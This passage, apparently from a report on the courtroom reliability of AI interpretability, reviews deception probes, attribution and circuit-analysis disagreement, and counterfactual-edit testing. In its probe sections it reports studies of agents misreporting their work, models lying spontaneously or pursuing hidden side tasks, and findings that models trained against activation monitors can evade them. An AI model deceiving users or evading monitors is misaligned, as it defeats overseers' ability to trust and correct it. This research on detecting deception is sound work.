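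Outsiders can't read the activations of Google's Gemini models, so Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained their probe on that model's activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. It detected 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%) with the threshold set for 1% false positives, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. With so few deceptive runs, the true sensitivity at 2% could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

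These sensitivities are measured per run, but the false positive rates are measured per turn. A deceptive run counts as detected if the probe fires anywhere in it, while the false positive rate is the share of neutral turns that the probe flags. Runs average 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent from turn to turn, the probe would flag about 15% of honest runs at a rate of 1% per turn, and about 28% at a rate of 2%.

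The high AUROC suggests that the true shares of honest runs flagged are lower, probably because false alarms cluster in a few runs. At the 2% setting the probe missed 16 deceptive runs, and any honest run above the threshold must have scored higher than all 16. If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 imply, a value of 0.979 means that at most about 5% of honest runs were above the threshold. At the 1% setting the limit is about 3%. At the 5% setting the probe missed no deceptive runs, so this argument gives no useful limit, and the probe could be flagging half of all honest runs. A court would need to know the share of honest runs flagged rather than the share of turns.

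In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) count false positives and missed detections by individual steps of an agent's work. They instructed their agents to pursue a hidden side task as well as the user's task. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest models flagged 73.0%, 64.5% and 45.6% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps that they scored, which guarantees the 1% rate on those steps, but it may not hold in other scenarios. Their probes also did well at ranking lies above honest denials in most of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, so probes can probably do better than the poor results in the table above.

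### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Researchers usually train probes on lies they instructed a model to tell, but a court would usually be interested in lies the model told without being asked. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on two Llama models. Each test case gives the model background facts, including an embarrassing one, and a user's question that touches on it. Most of the lies came from adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response", but in a minority of cases the model misled the user without one.

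The detector scored a lie higher than a truthful answer to the same question 90–100% of the time when the model had been told to lie, but only 53–72% of the time when the lie was spontaneous, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one. The overall AUROCs were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because more than nine in ten of the lies in the test were instructed.

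Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. In one case, a logistics system had let through explosives disguised as religious artefacts, and a religious leader asked how safe his donation shipments were. The response labelled deceptive disclosed the failure in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so it is hard to say what lie the detector missed when it gave both a score of 0.09.

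*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a much better result on a similar Llama model. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on instructed lies reached a balanced accuracy of up to 0.893 on spontaneous ones, and probes trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.980 on instructed ones. The two kinds of lie seem to share part of their representation. The directions in activation space that separated lies from honest answers had a cosine of about 0.5 between the two settings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

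The 0.893 came from the best choice of where in the text to train and apply the probe, and it is not a sensitivity at 1% false positives. Luikham trained probes on instructed lies to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers. These probes correctly classified 99.5% of spontaneous honest answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

The two studies probably differ in how blatant their spontaneous lies were, though nobody has tested this. Either way, an expert shouldn't quote a sensitivity measured on instructed lies in a case about a spontaneous lie, because that would introduce spectrum bias. Luikham's results also suggest training probes on spontaneous lies where possible, since probes trained this way lost little accuracy on instructed ones.

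### Who decides that a statement was a lie

In most of these studies, a language model applied the labels. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the models under test, and took three votes on each run. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini for the spontaneous lies and checked a sample of 120 responses by hand. The human and model labels matched on 85% of judgements about fabrication and 82% about omission. At least one label must be wrong wherever the two differ, so the average of the human and model error rates on fabrication is at least 7.5%.

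Labels this noisy can't support a claim of 1% false positives. If 5 in every 100 responses labelled honest are really lies, a perfect detector will flag those 5 and appear to have a false positive rate of 5%. Labelling responses by the instruction the model was given avoids relying on a judge's assessment, but a model told to play a role may not be lying in any ordinary sense.

The studies also define lying differently. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if its report materially misleads the user, judged against what the agent had observed, regardless of its intentions. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes something contrary to it. The first definition gives much more certain labels, but if the dispute is about whether an agent misreported its work, a court could settle it from the execution record without a probe. A court would need the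 probe most when no record exists and the dispute is about what the model believed, and the labels are least certain in those cases.

### Whether the calibration text matches real use

A threshold that flags 1% of everyday requests can flag a much larger share of other kinds of text. When Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same kind of text, it caught 90% of lies with a false positive rate below 3% on all but the smallest models. When they trained a detector on responses written mostly by other, stronger models and applied it to the smaller Llama model's own responses, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the most sensitive settings. Detectors that read Qwen models' activations and were trained on a different public collection of lies flagged over 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies.

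A company could largely fix this by calibrating on its own traffic, including fiction, role play and odd requests from its users. Some of that traffic may contain real lies, which would push the threshold too high and cause the detector to miss similar lies later. An expert who quotes a false positive rate should therefore be able to say which text it came from and who checked that the text was honest.

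### Whether the rate holds for a new model

Cooney and colleagues trained every detector separately for each of the 31 models, so their results evaluate a method for training probes, and no single probe has been tested on all 31 models. The method's results vary even within one model family. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 on MiniMax-M2 and 0.84 on its successor, MiniMax-M2.7. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probe's sensitivity varied by 27 percentage points across the three largest models.

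Smaller changes to a model may affect a probe less. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues gave their Llama models further training but kept using the original models' activations. As a check, they trained new probes on the changed models' activations, and the measured rates of undetected deception stayed about the same. They had deliberately limited how much the training could change each model, so this doesn't show that a probe would still work after a major release. Rebuilding a probe for a new release takes little work, but retesting it takes more, because somebody has to find or create lies in the new model and verify them.

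### The comparison with the polygraph

Polygraphs and probes both detect something that tends to accompany lying. But fear can also produce the bodily reactions that a polygraph records, and other features of the text can produce the activation pattern that a probe measures. In the sandbagging study, for example, double negatives set off the probes.

The ground truth for these detectors has weaknesses similar to those in polygraph research. When researchers instruct a model to lie, they are staging the deception, as polygraph laboratories do with mock crimes. Identifying lying models by their written reasoning is like identifying guilty suspects by their confessions, and Cooney and colleagues' tests leave out models that lie without revealing it in their reasoning.

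Companies would mostly use probes to screen large numbers of conversations for rare lies, so false alarms could easily outnumber real detections. Polygraphs are also weaker at screening than in their other uses. The polygraph's median AUROC was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. Cooney and colleagues' two probes did about as well on prompted lies, at 0.91 and 0.87, but both scored only 0.75 on trained lies. The test cases differ too much to rank the two methods, but these results give little reason to assume that probes detect lies better than polygraphs.

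People can learn to beat a polygraph, and earlier research has found that models trained to lower the scores of a monitor that reads their activations can learn to evade it. Cooney and colleagues did not train any model against their detectors, so their results may overstate how well the detectors would work on a model trained that way.

A probe has several advantages over a polygraph. A polygraph result depends partly on the examiner, whereas a fixed probe always gives the same score for the same activations. Researchers can test the probe on a hundred thousand honest responses, and the opposing side can repeat the test on responses it chooses. Nobody could give that many polygraph tests to people known to be truthful. A probe's false positive rate on a specified kind of text could therefore be much better established than a polygraph's ever was, though its sensitivity to natural lies might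 remain just as doubtful.

The polygraph has the advantage in other respects. Human bodies are similar enough that findings from one group of people can partly apply to another, but a probe trained on one model generally can't read another model's activations. A person also usually knows whether they are lying, while a model may repeat a false statement without believing or disbelieving it. The probe in *AgentDecept* differs even more from the polygraph because it reads GLM's activations while GLM processes what Gemini wrote, which is like attaching the polygraph to someone who is reading the suspect's statement. The probe may help to find suspicious statements, but it can't show what Gemini believed.

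Disagreement among scientists helped keep the polygraph out of court. Scientists also disagree about probes, but some of these disagreements should be easier to resolve. Luikham and Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues got different results on spontaneous lies from closely related Llama models, which anyone can download. Another laboratory could label both sets of lies by the same rules and run both probes on them.

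## Do two analysts reach the same explanation?

Researchers need verified examples of lying to measure a deception probe's errors, but they can measure whether two analysts agree without any ground truth. This takes only a second analysis of the same model, so an expert can check repeatability on the disputed model itself. If only one answer can be right, disagreement also sets a minimum error rate, because at least one analyst must be wrong.

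### Attribution methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the scores were not comparable because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

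Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method's top three features are income, debts and postcode, and another's are debts, income and age. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 67%, but none has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank agreement of 85% when both scored the same patches of the image.

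High feature agreement can be misleading when a model has few features. One of the datasets, on criminal defendants, has only seven features, so any two lists of the top five share at least three. The researchers also showed 25 practitioners conflicting explanations for this dataset and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

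*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, reports a similar pattern. Out of 17 features, SHAP and LIME had 8 in common in their top tens, while two random lists of ten would share about six. The two methods ranked 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. These rankings cover the whole dataset, but a lender that had to give an applicant the principal reasons for one refusal could also have to choose between two different rankings.

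Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and treat missing features in the same way. Gradients and SHAP values measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Krishna and colleagues' figures therefore can't be converted into a minimum error rate, but they suggest that two experts could often give a court different reasons for the same decision even if neither made a mistake.

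An expert who can't get access to a bank's model might train an imitation that makes the same decisions and explain that instead. This is risky because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, so a correct explanation of the imitation may be wrong about the bank's model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP explanations of models that made identical predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Agreement was much worse between different types of model, such as a linear model and one built from decision trees, than between models of the same type.

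### Two accounts of one small network

Circuit analysts give fuller explanations than a list of scores, but they have disagreed just as sharply. One well-documented case involves networks with a single hidden layer that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a list. The network receives two permutations of five items and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Five items have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 possible inputs, few enough for researchers to check them all.

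Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each of its two inputs, multiplies them, and picks the output that best fits the product. The evidence looked strong. Two patterns derived from the theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and the network's loss, a measure of its errors, fell by 70% when the researchers kept only those patterns.

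Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They concluded that each neuron helps to check whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, a family of rearrangements such as all those that send item 1 to position 5. Enough of these checks identify the answer. They argued that most of the evidence for matrices fitted cosets equally well, and tested their own account with interventions. In one, they changed the neurons so that negative values became positive instead of zero. The network's loss fell, as expected under the coset account but not the matrix account.

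Both papers passed peer review at the same leading conference, a year apart. If the two teams had testified on opposite sides of a case, each could have cited publication as a reason to admit its evidence.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each team had correctly described a property of individual neurons, but that neither had explained precisely how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller explanation that combines the two properties. To test it, they wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. The program can take shortcuts if the explanation is precise, but otherwise has to assume the worst case. With their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and took about a third of the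 time needed to try every input. With the coset explanation, it could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the networks.

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the program may have set the guarantee too low. Their most worrying result for a court is that when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, they got results in the same direction as before. An expert could therefore get the predicted results from a respectable set of causal tests even though the explanation is wrong.

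*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the dispute to inconsistent methods and uses it to argue for auditing standards. Inconsistent methods seem to be only part of the cause. The two teams studied the same task with the same network design, and each found something real. The gap became clear when someone applied a test that an incomplete explanation would fail.

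### One tool, 15,840 ways to use it

The group-operations dispute is a single case, so it can't show how often analysts would disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) estimates this for analysts who use the same circuit-finding software on the same model but choose different settings. The model was GPT-2 small, and its task was indirect-object identification, which means supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Mahale registered the plan and the pass marks before running the main experiment. An analyst makes seven choices, and every option came from a published implementation. The last column shows how often two analyses would still reach different claims if everyone made a given choice the same way.

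| Choice | What the analyst decides | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit's performance | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | What to put in place of the activations outside the circuit | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | What the software measures when it ranks connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How well a circuit must score to qualify | 70.7% |
| Corruption | Which altered sentences supply the replacement activations | 70.9% |
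| Prompt variant | Which form of the test sentences to use | 72.3% |
| Seed | Which sample of sentences to draw | 73.1% |

One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned it into a statement that a provider might file under Annex IV of the EU AI Act. The statement says whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it has few, a moderate number of or many components, so there are nine possible statements. Mahale wrote the rule as ordinary code because a language model might have described the same circuit differently each time.

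The flip rate F is the chance that two analyses picked at random reach different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that reached a particular claim, and the sum covers all claims. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five place the behaviour in early layers, three in late layers and two in middle layers. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 31 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree.

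In Mahale's experiment, F was 73.2%. Among the analyses that produced a claim, the most common was "early layers, many components", at 41.1%, followed by "late layers, few components", at 28.5%. When the claims were reduced to the layers alone, 57.3% of pairs still differed. The circuits themselves overlapped even less, with the median pair sharing only 4% of its connections.

Standardising the metric reduces disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but differences in the other six choices still make 59.4% of pairs disagree. A standards body could easily standardise the wrong choice. The ablation operator and the corruption together account for about 79% of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either one reduces the flip rate by only two or three percentage points.

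### A criterion for filing

Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a claim only if enough of the reasonable analyses agree on it. The provider would list the defensible settings, with a citation for each, publish the rule that turns circuits into claims, and run every combination of settings. At a tolerance of α, the evidence is fit to file if at least 1 − α of the analyses produce the most common claim. At 20%, the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, four in five analyses would have to agree, but only 41.1% did. Even the vaguest claim in the study, a statement for affected people with two possible versions, reached only 72.9%.

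An advantage of this criterion is that a regulator could apply it without deciding which settings are correct. But the provider draws up the list of settings and could leave out those that give unfavorable answers. It could also file an explanation so vague that every analysis supports it. The criterion also excludes analyses that produce no circuit, much as firearms researchers leave out inconclusive answers. If Mahale had counted analyses without a circuit, the most common claim's share would have been about 20%.

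The 73.2% comes from one author's study of one task in one small, old model, so it shouldn't be taken as the general rate at which circuit analysts disagree. Mahale planned a repeat on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The mix of settings was also uneven, because one of the four metrics almost always produced a circuit and another did so only 22% of the time.

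Circuit size matters even more. The model has 32,491 connections. A third of the circuits contained only 10 of them, and more than a quarter contained 10,000. "Late layers, few components" and "early layers, many components" may therefore partly describe the same mechanism at two cut-offs. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the software finds something that random selection doesn't. But between 34% and 58% of pairs still disagreed at every size from 10 to 2,000 connections, while none disagreed at 5,000 or 10,000.

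The smallest circuits also performed poorly, getting only about 51% of the examples right, which is about the same as guessing between two names. A careful analyst would probably not submit such a circuit as an explanation, and excluding circuits that fail at the task might lower the flip rate further.

### Why small choices matter

Analysts who choose different settings may be answering different questions without realising it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), whose software Mahale used, re-examined the published indirect-object circuit. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name, but the score could exceed 100% or fall below 0% under other reasonable procedures.

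Experts can truthfully report different scores for the same circuit just by doing the arithmetic in a different order. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points in one sentence and 1 point in another, while the circuit does so by 2 points in both. Averaging the margins first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.5 for the model, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

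Miller and colleagues also tested circuit-finding methods on networks compiled with Tracr. One of these networks calculates the share of "x" in a sequence, and one of its connections carries information about each symbol's position. If the analyst sets that connection to zero, the network fails, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If the analyst replaces it with activations from another sequence, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in both. When the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement that the methods used to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly. Some disagreements between analysts would therefore disappear if they said exactly what they were testing.

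Disagreements can also come from the data. Fixing the sample of sentences barely reduces disagreement in the table above, but the other six choices still vary there, so the sample may still matter. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured its effect separately. They drew 100 new samples from the same data, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They then compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an index of 0.799. Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the smaller GPT-2, which suggests that they may be less stable still in frontier models.

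Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. Two versions of the same method looked for the circuit a Llama model uses to continue a date with a later year, and found circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Only 3 connections appeared in both, yet each circuit matched the model's answer about 80% of the time.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that analysts should call a circuit stable only if the average index across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally valid, because some of it may be noise that more data or better approximations would remove.

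Two circuits can also differ in their connections without implying different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to switch between two rules.

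Mahale replies that the indirect-object circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but chance would produce almost all of that agreement, given how often each was right. This only partly answers the objection, because circuits that perform no better than guessing will make unrelated mistakes whatever mechanism the model uses.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

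Some agreement comes from the software. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two versions of a model that predicts steps in simple logic proofs. In one version, training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions) that mattered most in each version. The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking whichever head came first in its numbering. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average. Two analysts who run the same package could also agree because it breaks ties the same way for both.

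Sheng and Fu also repeated the extraction on a single model and compared groups of connections. The index was 0.78–0.80, close to the level that Méloux and colleagues propose for a stable circuit. But random selections of the same size scored 0.75–0.77 in the version with most weights at zero. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without the score expected by chance. Some broader findings were more consistent. For example, different extraction methods agreed on which training conditions led to larger circuits.

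Even agreement well above chance would not show that an explanation is correct, because Mahale's criterion limits only the minimum error rate, not the maximum. If exactly one of Mahale's nine claims is true, at least 58.9% of the analyses must be wrong, since the most common claim accounts for 41.1% of them. If 95% had agreed, the minimum would have fallen to 5%, but the maximum would still have been 100%, because the majority could be wrong.

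The random circuits in the same study show that results can agree without reflecting the model's behaviour. Those with 1,000 or more connections touched every component in the model, so the rule produced the same claim each time. They would pass the filing criterion at any tolerance, even though their connections were chosen at random. To learn how often the majority is right, researchers would have to run the same combinations of settings on a network whose circuit they already know, such as one from InterpBench.

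## Tests on natural behaviour and in professional use

Courts will mostly ask about behaviour that nobody deliberately built into a model, such as a bank's model refusing an applicant or a chatbot missing a medical emergency. In these cases, there is no known correct explanation to compare a method's answer with. Researchers can still test a claim that some feature of the input caused the behaviour by changing that feature and running the model again.

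### How CHIVE finds causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this check with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. It runs a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigating agent reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
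3. The agent edits the prompt to test a possible cause and collects 30 new responses. Another model answers the fixed question for each response, which gives the new rate. The agent usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
4. A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function that multiplies a random fraction by a parameter named "max", rounds down, and adds a parameter named "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, usually 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

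Gemma still got the range wrong about 93% of the time when it was given the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code didn't cause the error. The names "upper" and "lower" produced the error 57% of the time. Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggested instead of doing the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits as ground truth, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between. With 30 responses before and after the edit, chance alone would almost never produce a change of 50 points.

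The false claims are good negative cases because each describes a cause that the agent had selected for testing. They play the same role as lookalike prints in a fingerprint study.

### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then scored interpretability tools much as *Pando* does, by whether the tools improve predictions of a model's behaviour. They gave an agent a conversation and a claim, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions the agent could also use a tool that reads the model's activations, with a limit of five calls. They tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

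| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers tried hard to overturn this result, but the tools still didn't help. They repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. They varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call covered, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. They also removed the filters that had excluded vague or unreliable claims, which left 4,433 claims about Gemma.

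The researchers also had little reason to want this outcome. Karvonen led development of activation oracles, and the other three authors helped develop natural-language autoencoders. A negative result is more convincing than a positive one when developers validate their own tools, as they have with much of the DNA-mixture software.

The agents did take account of the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude correctly identified 63% of the edits that changed the behaviour, down from 73%. It also wrongly predicted an effect for 19% of the edits that made no difference, down from 26%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate both fell, much as they would if Claude had required more evidence before predicting an effect. An expert who quoted only the lower false positive rate could present this as an improvement.

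The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for 3 of 479 true claims. Sometimes its descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

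### Why planted faults may be easier

Similar tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to the readable traces that narrow retraining leaves. If researchers have trained a model to conceal a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the auditor can already read.

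This explanation is plausible, although the benefit on planted behaviours was itself uneven. In AuditBench, for example, sparse autoencoders added little.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained English prompts paired with answers in other languages. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, at least 60% of attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses. Four cases are suggestive at most, but an expert who says that a tool "discovered" a cause should expect to be asked whether someone could have guessed it without the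 tool.

A model's own account of its behaviour needs the same scrutiny. When asked to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its written reasoning, it attributed the choice to the programme's popularity. When the agent moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models make predictions but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

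### What the CHIVE result leaves open

Anyone with access to the model can run an edit instead of predicting its effect, so doing well on this test would not by itself make a tool useful. Karvonen and colleagues intend the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. They regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. That seems reasonable but isn't conclusive, because a tool might detect a suspicion that appears nowhere in the text and still be useless for predicting the effect of renaming a parameter.

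The test also excluded methods that change a model's activations, such as steering and activation patching, because using them is close to running the experiment. Circuit analysis might reveal causal links that activations alone do not. Nobody knows the best achievable score, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit.

CHIVE studies only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so a backdoor that almost never activates would not appear in the data. Most claims in the main test also concern causes that a language model judged to be concrete.

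For many disputes, the editing procedure may be more useful than the tools it was built to test. An investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating models, and it measures a change that the opposing side can reproduce. To test whether a chatbot would have given different advice to a patient of another age, an expert can change the age, collect a few hundred responses and report how often the chatbot gave the advice at each age.

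### Explaining credit refusals

Researchers had already applied a similar idea to lending. FinRegLab, a US non-profit, and Stanford academics published an evaluation in 2022 and updated it a year later in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). Seven companies supplied tools for explaining credit models. The researchers added open-source methods, including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

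Everyone analysed the same models, which the researchers had trained on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. One task was to identify the features behind individual refusals, which a lender needs to do before it can tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so Blattner and colleagues tested what should follow if a tool had named the right features. Other applicants with similar values for those features should usually be refused too. Improving those features should also reduce the predicted risk of default more than improving features chosen at random, or features closely correlated with the named ones. The comparison with correlated features is much harder to pass. For example, if a tool names payments 60 days late, improving that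 feature has to reduce the predicted risk more than improving the feature for payments 90 days late.

Some tools passed these tests on both simple and complex models. Others did no better than correlated or even random features. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger on complex models, where lenders most need explanations.

Blattner and colleagues concealed the companies' identities in their report and changed the code names from one section to the next. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but a lender can't use the results to find out whether the tool it bought failed.

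A tool can pass this test without giving an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal. If a model uses 300 features, for example, a tool that names the fifth to eighth most important reasons would easily beat four features chosen at random. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, they can compare tools only with one another and with these baselines. They also could not test how lenders turn features into the wording of a refusal notice, because the data provider had hidden the features' descriptions.

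The tools that passed agreed with one another fairly well. Most of their disagreements on complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. These results are more encouraging than Krishna and colleagues' finding that attribution methods often disagree. They suggest that some disagreement comes from poor tools, which a fidelity test could exclude, and some from dividing features too finely.

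An accurate explanation did not always help people change the outcome. Even with the best tools, improving a few of the features named in an explanation was unlikely to turn a refusal into an approval. Some companies recommended removing the features that contributed most to disparities between groups, such as racial groups, but this did not make the models significantly fairer and made their predictions considerably worse. Automated methods that took fairness into account while building the model worked better.

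### Hazards that a probe finds and a model misses

*Interpretability without actionability*, by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), is about the same gap between describing a model and correcting it, but in medicine. The researchers gave language models 400 patient cases and asked whether each needed action. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled each case, and 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

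Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, appeared to detect 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Yet linear probes on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Qwen seemed to contain the information, so Basu and colleagues tried to make it act on it. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that users can adjust. Steerling-8B detected 51 hazards (35%).

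| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting concepts linked to hazards | Steerling | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Adjusting random concepts | Steerling | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Setting 20 sparse autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
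| Steering at layer 23 | Qwen | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

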